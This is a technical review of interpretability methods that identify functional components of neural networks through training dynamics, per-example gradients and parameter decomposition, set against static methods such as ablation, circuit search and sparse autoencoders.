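# Using training dynamics rather than final weights to identify functional components of neural networks

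## Functional components and three ways to look for them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that most of this research treats a trained model as static. Researchers ask which parts of the network do what after training has ended and the numbers that define the network have stopped changing.

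A smaller body of work looks for components by studying how the network learns. Its premise is that weights that do one job together also tend to change together during training, to be sensitive to the same disturbances, or to trace back to the same training examples. If that holds, a researcher could find a component before knowing what it does.

### Networks, training and ablation

A network's parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in its calculations, and a large language model has billions of them. Such a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its loss measures how poor the predictions are, and is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that really came next. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Each step of gradient descent computes the gradient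 on a batch of examples, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the parameters, L is the loss on the batch and η is the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training, and the last checkpoint is the finished network.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Interpretability research mostly relies on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position the network keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer then adds its output to the stream. A layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions.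 Each head computes how much weight to give every earlier position and copies over a transformed version of what is stored there. The MLP works on each position separately, through a row of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions.

Because these parts only add to the stream, a researcher can replace one part's output with zero or an average and run the rest of the network as before to see how the predictions change. This is called ablation. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that the measured effect varies with the replacement value, and that removing heads one at a time can miss a function that several heads share, since the remaining heads may still perform it.

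### The induction head

One of the best-studied parts of a transformer is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text has mentioned "Marisol Quint" once and the word "Marisol" comes up again. The head attends to the token after the earlier "Marisol" and raises the probability of "Quint". In the usual notation, [A][B] … [A] leads to [B]. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines the head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Because the tokens are random, the head can't predict them just by having memorised which words tend to follow which.

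One head cannot do this alone. A head determines where to attend by comparing the content of the current position with the content of each earlier one. Here it needs to attend to B because A came just before it, but B's own content does not include that information. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds it by copying each token's identity into the next position. The induction head can then attend to the position marked as preceded by A. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in ordinary one-layer transformers, which have no earlier layer to do this copying.

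The same researchers followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. In small attention-only models, almost all of the benefit of having more preceding text came from induction heads. For small models with MLPs, the researchers consider the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism behind this benefit, and they ran no ablations on their largest models.

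The two heads form a functional component, meaning a set of parameters, neurons, attention heads or directions in weight space that together perform one identifiable computation. They are also a circuit, a group of connected components whose joint role in a behaviour has been tested by intervening on the network. Researchers sometimes call the pair an "induction head", but the term properly refers to the later head.

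A component of this kind is larger than a head, but components can also be smaller than a head or cut across heads, because one head may take part in more than one computation. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passed their attention test on repeated random tokens. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, the same head also attended to the words to be translated next. This is arguably one job rather than two, since literal copying could be the special case of translation in which the two languages are the same. The number of components therefore depends on how general a description one accepts.

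Neurons are no more reliable as units. Barez and colleagues describe the common finding that a single neuron responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks encode more features than they have dimensions, so the features must overlap. This remains a hypothesis for large language models. Individual coordinates in the residual stream mean even less. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the adjoining matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour. Heads and neurons are divisions of the architecture, and a researcher who starts from them is already guessing where the boundaries between functional components lie. Some learning-based methods avoid that guess, while others take the heads as given and only sort them.

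### Static, response-based and history-based evidence

Static analysis studies the weights or activations of one finished network, without using information about how the network learned or would learn. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input. Static methods include ablation, probes and sparse autoencoders. Probes are simple classifiers that test whether the activations contain some piece of information, and sparse autoencoders are models trained to reconstruct activations from a few features in a large dictionary. To find the induction pair with static analysis, one could feed the network repeated random tokens, pick out the heads that attend to the right place, and ablate them.

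A response-based method asks how one checkpoint would change, or how its loss would change, under a small push to its weights or data. For a small displacement δ of the parameters,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The vector g is the gradient, and the matrix H is the Hessian, which describes the curvature, or how fast the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values in a given direction. Late in training, the gradients of single examples are still nonzero, but they point in different directions and cancel, so the gradient averaged over all the data is close to zero. Each per-example gradient shows which weights a further training step on that example would change most, while the curvature shows which changes to the weights would raise the loss. Researchers also use the same neighbourhood of a checkpoint to estimate the local learning coefficient, which measures how many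 parameter directions the loss effectively constrains.

A history-based method compares several checkpoints, or recorded updates, from an actual training run. For the induction pair, it would test whether the previous-token head formed before the later head or at the same time, and whether the weights of both changed at the same steps.

Much of the work called training dynamics is response-based and needs only one checkpoint. The kinds are easy to confuse, as two methods for tracing a prediction back to training data show. An influence function estimates how the prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more, using gradients and curvature at the final weights. TracIn, which Barez and colleagues also survey, takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient at each of several saved checkpoints, weights it by the step size, and sums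 the results. Both methods use gradients to rank training examples, but TracIn also uses the training run itself, so it alone can indicate when in training an example mattered.

Anyone with a network's final weights and suitable data can apply a response-based method, whereas a history-based method needs records saved during training. However, a response measured at the end of training describes what further learning would do. Using it to explain how a component formed requires assuming that the weights that would move together now are the same ones that moved together as the component formed.

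Static and response-based evidence also overlap more than they appear to. Ji and colleagues show that changing a component's weights has exactly the same effect on the predictions as keeping the weights fixed and patching in the resulting change to the component's output. Every change to a component's weights is therefore also an intervention on its activations, like those used in static analysis but usually much smaller than an ablation. A response also becomes a history when it is measured at many checkpoints, as Ji and colleagues did with curvature for every head and MLP of a billion-parameter model.

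### Grouping examples and grouping parameters

The per-example gradients at a checkpoint form a table with one row for each training example and one column for each parameter. Researchers can look for structure by grouping similar rows or similar columns. Examples with similar rows would change the network in similar ways, so grouping them shows which behaviours belong together. Grouping similar columns shows which weights belong together, because the same examples affect them. This is one form of co-updating, the tendency of parameters to be changed by the same examples or at the same training steps.

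Ideally, the two groupings match. Passages with repeated names, phrases or lines of code would then form one group of rows, and the weights of the previous-token head and the induction head would form the corresponding group of columns. But the groupings may not match, because two mechanisms may serve one kind of example, or one mechanism may serve many kinds.

Methods often group examples or network components, but not both. POLCA, as Barez and colleagues describe it, clusters examples whose losses follow similar paths over training. The clusters correspond to concepts that the model learned abruptly, but they do not show where in the network any concept is located. The survey reports a study that estimated the local learning coefficient separately for each head of a two-layer transformer and found that heads of the same type had similar curves across training. This groups heads by similarity,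 but heads that work together need not be similar. A previous-token head and an induction head do different things and could well land in different clusters while forming one circuit. To get from either grouping to a circuit, someone still has to intervene on the weights involved and check that the relevant behaviour changes.

### The Pythia checkpoints

History-based research was for a long time hard to do outside the companies that trained the models. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) changed that with a suite of 16 language models from EleutherAI, a research organisation that releases its models openly. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, it trained all sizes on the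 same data in the same order.

Every Pythia model comes with 154 public checkpoints. Training ran for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or roughly 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI saved the parameters at the start and after every thousand steps, for 144 evenly spaced checkpoints, plus ten more at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. Among comparable public suites at the time, GPT-Neo offered 30 checkpoints for its least documented model, BLOOM offered 8 and OPT offered 2. Pythia also includes tools for reconstructing exactly which text a model saw at each step, so researchers can connect a change in the weights to the data that came just before it.

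One of the suite's own case studies describes a change during training that the final checkpoint alone would not reveal. After about 65,000 steps, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on tasks whose key terms were frequent in the training data. Earlier checkpoints did not show this correlation, and smaller models largely lacked it throughout training.

The record of training is still coarse. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and a window of that width would contain only one or two of Pythia's evenly spaced checkpoints. The computation required also leads researchers to skip checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads come to handle words with several meanings, used all 154 checkpoints for a later Pythia model of just 14 million parameters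 but only 20 for the larger models. The original suite also has only one run for each size and dataset, so researchers cannot use it to tell which patterns are typical of training and which are peculiar to that run. Barez and colleagues cite later work with different random seeds, in which capabilities generally appeared at similar stages but some runs differed substantially from the rest.

### Three disputed questions

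It is not settled whether learning-based methods find the same circuits as interventions. Ji and colleagues divide this question into two tests. The first is whether the components that the loss constrains most tightly at a single checkpoint also matter most under ablation. The second is whether the two measurements change at the same times across checkpoints. A mismatch would be hard to interpret because the circuit found by intervention depends on what researchers choose to ablate and what they put in its place, so either method could be wrong.

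Researchers disagree more sharply about the value of training history. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, Naomi Saphra criticised methods that look only at a model's final state, because without knowing how the model developed, it is hard to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis. Saphra later adapted a famous remark about evolution for Quanta Magazine (2025): "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." *Position* (2026) adds the practical argument that understanding the course of training lets people intervene before it ends, for instance by rebalancing the data when an unwanted bias begins to form. The opposing argument is that people use the finished network, so if an ablation shows what a head does now, the head's history may add little. That history may even mislead, since the heads that carry out an algorithm can change during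 training while the algorithm stays the same.

The remaining dispute is over whether internal signals show that a capability is forming before behavioural tests do. In some cases the internal structure did come first, but Barez and colleagues judge nearly all of this evidence retrospective, because researchers worked out the completed mechanism, derived a measure from it, and then ran that measure on saved checkpoints. Someone watching a training run in progress would have to choose the measure before knowing what would form.

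## The case for analysing only the finished network

A network's output depends only on its input and its current parameters. If two training runs used different data but ended at the same parameters, the two networks would give the same output for every input, and every ablation would have the same effect in both. On this view, training history may help researchers decide where to look for a component, but the final weights determine what the component does.

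Researchers can also test claims about a finished network directly. If they think an attention head copies names, they can remove the information about names from its input and check whether the copying stops. Claims about how the network developed during training are harder to test. Two heads may have formed together because one depends on the other, or because the same data affected both. To find out which, researchers would have to change something and train the network again.

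Most open models, unlike Pythia, come with only their final weights, so there is often no training history to study. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) analyses weight matrices from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B using only the trained models and text.

Developmental interpretability studies networks through their training. According to Barez and colleagues, its premise is that many properties that are hard to analyse at a fixed checkpoint become understandable through the process that produced them. The argument about identical parameters does not refute this, because the weights can contain information that no one is able to extract. The case for static analysis therefore depends on how well its methods find components in practice.

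### Finding circuits by intervention

Ablating a head shows whether it matters, but not which later components use its output. Activation patching tests whether a component carries specific information. A researcher runs the network on two prompts that differ in one respect, then repeats the first run with one component's output taken from the second. If the prediction moves towards the second prompt's answer, the component carried information about the difference. Path patching applies the same test to a single connection by giving the replaced output to only one later component, while the others receive the original.

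One well-known circuit in GPT-2 small handles sentences such as "When Nadia and Tomas reached the station, Tomas gave the ticket to", where the next word should be "Nadia". Some attention heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Their output goes to "S-inhibition" heads, which steer the attention of name-mover heads away from the repeated name, so that the name-mover heads copy the other name into the prediction. Researchers identified this circuit with interventions, as Ji and colleagues did their bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B.

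Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the search. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the algorithm, which treats the network as a graph whose edges carry activations from one part to another. It works backwards from the output, ablating each edge in turn and permanently deleting it if the output hardly changes, until only the edges of the circuit remain.

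This takes many runs of the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports 33 to 43 minutes per circuit for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and 13.9 hours for one with 1.4 billion. Edge attribution patching is a faster approximation. It estimates the effect of every edge at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, then keeps the highest-scoring edges.

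Two ratios then measure how good the circuit is. Faithfulness is the probability the circuit alone gives to the right answer, divided by the probability the full network gives it. Completeness is the same ratio for the network with the circuit removed. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. In one example from *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a circuit of only 11 neurons scored 0.95 for faithfulness and 0.2 for completeness, so without those neurons the network still gave the right answer a fifth of its original probability.

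### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Circuit searches usually start from heads or neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its parts from the network's activations. For an activation vector x it computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + c.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the vector f gives the strength of each feature. There are usually far more features than dimensions in x. In a common version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and test it by removing its direction from the activations. They have also matched SAE features with clusters built from susceptibilities, which measure how components respond to shifts in the data.

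An SAE describes what a network represents at one point in the network, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through sparse features, so it can replace the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can write to several later layers. With these replacements, researchers can draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, in which the nodes are the active features. The weight of each edge is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the later feature's sensitivity to it. Researchers discard the weak edges, follow the strong ones from the prompt to the predicted token, and suppress features along the way to check that the prediction changes as the graph implies.

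However, the transcoder stand-in has much wider layers than the original network and can perform computations that the original cannot, so a tidy graph may describe the stand-in better than it describes the original. Features also depend on the size of the dictionary. With a larger dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones, and it is unclear which version the network uses.

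### Clustering the weight graph

Another static approach, which needs no text, treats each neuron as a node and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. It then looks for groups of neurons that are strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to the rest. The normalised cut is a standard score for a division into groups. For each group, it divides the weight of the connections leaving the group by the total weight of its neurons' connections, then adds up the results. A lower score means the groups are more cleanly separated.

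The size of a weight is a poor guide to its function. In a ReLU network, one can double the weights and bias going into a neuron and halve the weights coming out without changing any output, but the graph formed by the weights changes and may divide into different clusters. A large weight may also connect to a neuron that outputs zero on every realistic input. Clusters in this graph can suggest components, but researchers still need to test them by intervention.

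### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition also works on the weights, but judges their parts by what they do on real inputs. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the complete list of parameters as a sum,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Every P has as many entries as θ, so one component can include pieces of several heads or layers, and two components can share a neuron. Braun and colleagues reason that the parameters are the natural place to look for mechanisms because gradient descent forms mechanisms by changing the parameters. Although this premise is about training, their method uses no record of the training process.

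The components must meet three requirements. They must be faithful, which here means that they add up to the original weights (the faithfulness of a circuit is a different property). They should be minimal, meaning that as few as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input. Each component should also be simple, meaning that it spans few layers and its matrices have low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output.

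Without the first demand, the components could be unrelated to the network's weights. Without the second, one could treat each neuron as a component, which is accurate but takes a great many components to explain any output. Without the third, the whole network could count as a single component.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) searches for such components by gradient descent. For each input, it estimates every component's contribution from the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. It then runs the network using the sum of the k highest-scoring components as its weights, and adjusts the components to bring the output closer to the original network's. Other penalties keep the sum of all components close to θ and the rank of each component low. The gradients approximate the effect of ablating each component but take less compute. APD does not use them to predict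 how the network would learn.

### Recovering known mechanisms in toy models

Braun and colleagues tried APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses five input features into two dimensions and reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each feature uses its own column of W, so the correct decomposition has five components of one column each. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, could give at most two components. The APD components pointed in almost the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short.

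In a harder case, a network with 50 neurons had to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs. APD produced a component for each of the 100 functions, although some components also contained part of a second function. When the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers, the components spanned both layers, and more of them contained part of a second function.

APD could not scale because each component takes as much memory as the whole network. It also works only for a narrow range of settings, including k, and nobody knows the right k in advance for a realistic model. Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a replacement, SPD, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ. Each subcomponent reads from the direction v_c and writes to u_c. Researchers can later group the subcomponents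 into larger components.

SPD also drops the gradient scores. Instead, a small trained network assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and trains the decomposition to keep the output the same. A subcomponent with a g of 1 is therefore unchanged, while one with a g of 0 must be removable in whole or in part, whatever happens to the other unimportant subcomponents. A penalty pushes every g towards zero, so only subcomponents needed to produce the output should keep a high value.

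In the five-feature network, the SPD subcomponents matched the columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and were less than 1% too short. In the 100-function network, APD had earlier divided the MLP's output matrix into roughly one component per function, but the SPD results pointed to a single rank-50 component that the network uses as a unit. The researchers attribute APD's result to a poorly chosen k. Although they had designed the task, they had not been sure beforehand which answer was right.

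### Decomposing a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete but small language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search for the most damaging combination of ablations among the subcomponents marked as unimportant, and trains the decomposition to withstand it. The researchers explain the need for this search with an extreme case, in which someone invents a separate component for every training text, marks it as important only for that text, and reproduces every output without learning anything about the network. Such components would interfere with one another if someone switched on several at once.

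The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and the researchers trained it on part of the Pile. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were ever in use. On average, 205 were important at any one token position, about 2% of those in use.

The original model's loss was 2.71. With only the subcomponents of nonzero importance switched on, it rose to 2.94, about the model's loss after 12% of its training compute. The Goodfire researchers cite earlier work that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features, after which the model performed as if it had received 10% of its training compute. The comparison is loose because the two models differ so much in size.

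The decomposition found components that span several attention heads. In the second layer, attention to the previous token came largely from one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent with substantial weight in several heads. Removing their interaction eliminated attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown it. One of these heads attends mostly to the previous token, and a researcher starting from heads would call it the previous-token head. If this spread across heads is typical, searches that take heads as their units will draw some component boundaries in the wrong place.

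For the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would produce this word and found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. One path carried the information that a princess is female, and another responded to the verb "lost". But when the researchers let the remaining subcomponents be partly active in the most damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents withstood this test better, keeping the probability at 0.443. Many circuit searches only check that a circuit works with everything else switched off, so the circuits they find may be much too small.

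The researchers also edited the model by hand, changing the write direction of one subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons so that the model completed them as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects. The researchers say they chose an easy case.

VPD subcomponents split less than transcoder features do. Bushnaq and colleagues found that 57% of the features in transcoders with about 4,000 features had more than one match in transcoders with about 32,000. The figure was 2.7% between VPD runs of different sizes. Transcoders also learned to compensate for one another's errors. Some raised the loss by as little as 0.18 under the conditions used in training, but by about 3 when the inputs to each layer contained errors from earlier layers. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under either condition. The best transcoders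 were more accurate under their training conditions, but less faithful to the individual steps of the computation.

It is doubtful that VPD works in larger models. Cao and colleagues applied it to single matrices and asked a language model to pick the odd one out from five text examples, four of which activated the same component. The language model picked correctly 37% of the time for VPD in GPT-2 small, 20% in Gemma-2-2B and 22% in Qwen-3-8B, where guessing would give 20%. Their own method ties each weight component to a feature in the activations and trains it to reproduce the output of its own matrix. The success rates for that method were 68%, 62% and 57% in the same three models.

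They also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and found components matching the known parts of the two-name circuit. Deleting one pair from an S-inhibition head largely suppressed the attention pattern that the circuit relies on. But their training loss has no term that makes the components add up to the weights, which was Braun and colleagues' first requirement. Dropping that requirement partly explains how they reached this scale, but it also moved them back towards the activation methods that parameter decomposition was meant to improve on.

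### Backup heads and the lack of ground truth

Removing one head at a time from the two-name circuit is known to give misleading results, because backup heads take over much of the copying when the usual name-mover heads are missing.

Researchers can respond by ablating groups of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups in language models from three families. This deals with redundancy inside a group, but the number of subsets doubles with each added neuron, so testing every subset of a whole network is impossible. The results can also depend on the choice of replacement value. In one of the study's tests, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

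VPD offers a more general answer because it requires every combination of unimportant subcomponents to be removable. If either of two subcomponents can do a job without the other, removing both ruins the prediction even though removing one changes nothing, so VPD cannot correctly mark both as unimportant. In practice, training covers only some of the combinations. When the Goodfire researchers searched for a damaging one, the divergence between the predictions of the original and the ablated model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so the model still needed some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The researchers don't aim for complete robustness, because a long enough search can also exploit random interference from weights that the model is not really using.

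The lack of ground truth is harder to address. Nobody has a list of the real components of a large language model, and there may be no single correct list. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with a different random seed, the write directions of the best-matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way and 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. They suggest that many different decompositions may be equally faithful to the network. Research on toy networks small enough to check every candidate explanation supports this. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

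Testbeds such as *Sparse Transformer* give researchers a language model with known reference directions, but success there may not carry over to ordinary models. Defenders of static analysis can reply that a decomposition is useful if it correctly predicts the effects of new interventions, even if other decompositions do too, and that training records don't list the true components either.

Some researchers already combine decomposition with signals from learning. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes local loss landscape decomposition, a method related to APD that also looks for directions in the weights that matter on only a few inputs. It finds them by reconstructing the gradients of individual examples instead of the weights.

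## Grouping by the gradient updates that examples and weights share

Grouping the rows or columns of a table of per-example gradients can find components only if examples that use the same computation have similar gradients for the weights involved in it and near-zero gradients for other weights.

Suppose a network has four weights, and three training examples have the gradients

g₁ = (2, 1, 0, 0), g₂ = (1, 2, 0, 0), g₃ = (0, 0, 3, 1).

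Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two gradients match. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between g₁ and g₂ is (2·1 + 1·2)/(√5·√5) = 0.8, and the similarity between either of them and g₃ is 0. The first two examples therefore form one group, and the third is in a group by itself.

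The weights fall into groups in the same way. Across the three examples, the first weight has the gradients (2, 1, 0) and the second has (1, 2, 0), so their cosine is also 0.8. The third and fourth weights have (0, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 1), so their cosine is 1, and both have a cosine of 0 with the first two. The groups of examples and weights match here because the first two examples update only the first two weights and the third example updates only the last two.

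An example that uses both skills could have the gradient g₄ = (1, 1, 1, 1). Its cosine is about 0.67 with g₁ and 0.63 with g₃, so it does not clearly belong to either group. The weights still separate fairly well into two pairs. With g₄ included, the cosines are 0.83 and 0.89 within the pairs and at most 0.29 between weights in different pairs. But g₄ could also come from a third skill that uses all four weights, and one example is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

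Most weights in a real network belong to matrices. If a matrix W turns an input x into Wx, its gradient at a single token position is exᵀ, where e gives the rate at which the loss would change with each output. The cosine between two such gradients is the cosine between the inputs multiplied by the cosine between the e vectors. Two examples therefore have similar gradients only if similar information enters the matrix and its output affects the loss in a similar way. This makes comparing gradients a stricter test than comparing activations, but it is biased toward grouping examples with the same next token. The vector e depends on that token, so these examples tend to have similar gradients near the output even if the network reached its predictions differently.

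### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described an early attempt to apply this to a language model. It also proposed a theory that networks learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th most common quantum helps on a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), then a network with the first n quanta has a loss that exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to n^−α. The average loss then falls smoothly as networks grow, even though each skill appears suddenly. The researchers confirmed that this can happen by training networks on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks, each of which the networks learned abruptly.

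Borrowing from genetics, they called a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. Their clustering method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, treats every prediction as monogenic. It has four steps:

1. For each of a set of tokens, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and divide it by its length.
2. Compute the cosine c between every pair of gradients.
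3. Convert each cosine to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π, which runs from 0 to 1.
4. Treat the tokens as nodes in a graph, with the similarities as the strengths of the connections. Then apply spectral clustering, which uses the main eigenvectors of the graph's matrix to divide it into a chosen number of tightly connected groups.

Michaud and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 tokens and the smallest model in the original Pythia suite, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They used only tokens that the model predicted with a probability above about 90%, and set the number of clusters to 400. Many clusters were coherent. In one, the model was continuing a numerical sequence, and the correct tokens were different numbers. In most clusters, however, the correct token was always the same. After reading the examples, the researchers judged that those in a cluster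 usually also shared a reason for the prediction, but the method's bias towards grouping examples with the same next token makes these clusters weaker evidence than the numerical one.

The theory also predicts how quickly cluster sizes fall from largest to smallest. On a logarithmic plot, the predicted slope was −1.08 and the measured slope was about −1.24. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

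The researchers acknowledged that the clusters provide examples of skills to study but do not explain the mechanism behind any of them. They also considered it probably unrealistic to assume that each token depends on one quantum, since the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes. They called the method neither very principled nor scalable. Even 10,000 tokens require about 50 million comparisons between gradients with millions of entries each. POLCA, the loss-clustering method from *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), needs several checkpoints instead.

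### Gradient Atoms

A method can assign an example to more than one cluster. In the four-weight network, the mixed example's (1, 1, 1, 1) is the sum of (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so a method that allows sums can assign it to both skills. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) approximates each example's gradient as a weighted sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a shared dictionary. The approach resembles a sparse autoencoder, but decomposes gradients instead of activations.

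Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a language model from Google, on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that add to them. The 2.2 million trained parameters were all in the attention layers, so the atoms could not include any MLP weights. Before the decomposition, Rosser divided each gradient's component in each main direction of curvature by roughly the square root of the curvature there. Otherwise, the few directions in which the loss is steepest would have dominated the result. This step also compressed each gradient to 6,800 numbers.

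Rosser measured the coherence of each of the 500 atoms as the average cosine between the original gradients of the 20 examples that used it most. Only 5 atoms scored above 0.5 and 43 above 0.1, and Rosser regards most of the others as noise or overly broad mixtures. The five most coherent atoms corresponded to kinds of task (short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories) rather than subjects such as science or history. The results depended on how strongly the method penalised the use of extra atoms. With a penalty ten times weaker, a typical atom covered half of the training examples, and with one ten times stronger, no example used any atom.

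Rosser then tested five atoms by adding them to the model's weights or subtracting them, at five strengths in each direction. For each atom, the model answered 100 questions and a program counted how often the behaviour appeared.

| Behaviour | Coherence of atom | Unsteered model | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code blocks | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
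| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

Rosser calls the third behaviour "refusal", although it consists of replies such as "Please provide the input" to incomplete instructions. After steering, the model answered these instructions with "Okay."

The rise in bulleted lists is the most impressive result, since arbitrary damage to the weights would be unlikely to produce it. The falls are weaker evidence because a badly damaged model stops doing many things, and the model steered with the yes-or-no atom became incoherent at high strengths. Rosser compared each steered model with the unsteered one but not with models whose weights were moved equally far in random directions, which would have shown how much of the suppression was specific to the atom. An atom's coherence score was also a poor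 guide to the size of its effect, since the bulleted-list atom had one of the lowest scores in the table.

Even a successful atom may not be a functional component. Its direction comes from the gradients of examples with bulleted lists, and moving the weights against those gradients is what further training on such examples would do. This would probably produce more bulleted lists whether the model has a single list-making component or many unrelated weights that each make lists slightly more likely.

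### Tests on known mechanisms and features

Small networks with known mechanisms allow a stricter test. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) uses such networks to test local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), the relative of APD that reconstructs gradients instead of weights. L3D replaces the ordinary training loss with the difference between the network's output on one input and its output on another input chosen at random, then computes the gradient of that difference. This gradient does not vanish when the network's prediction is already correct.

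On a five-feature network like the one in the APD tests, L3D found one direction in weight space for each feature, almost parallel to the true one. In a harder test, a network computed weighted sums of ten inputs with only five hidden units, so its computations shared weights. The researchers read the coefficients of these sums off the L3D directions, and they matched the true ones with an r² of 0.92. The researchers also moved the weights of some of the toy networks along single directions. Even in a network with four hidden layers that squared each of its five inputs, each move mainly affected the output for the relevant input. Very large moves began to affect other outputs too, as expected from a method that relies on gradients at one point.

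The evidence from a language model is weaker. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed one attention block of an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories into 100 directions, with a reconstruction error of 40%. Several directions affected recognisable continuations, such as "you" after "Thank", but the researchers identified these directions by looking at the texts each one affected most and did not repeat the interventions from the toy networks.

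*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) uses a table of dot products between examples' gradients instead of a dictionary. This table is the empirical neural tangent kernel, and its gradients are of the network's outputs rather than its loss. Each eigenvector of the table assigns a number to every example, so it can serve as a candidate feature. Using 1,024 story excerpts and the language model Gemma-3-270M, Lin checked whether any of the 25 strongest eigenvectors at each layer picked out grammatical features of the next word, such as being a noun or a plural. On 13 of 14 features, the best eigenvector did better than the best of the same number of principal components of the activations. Most of the differences were modest. For plurals, the scores were 0.80 and 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

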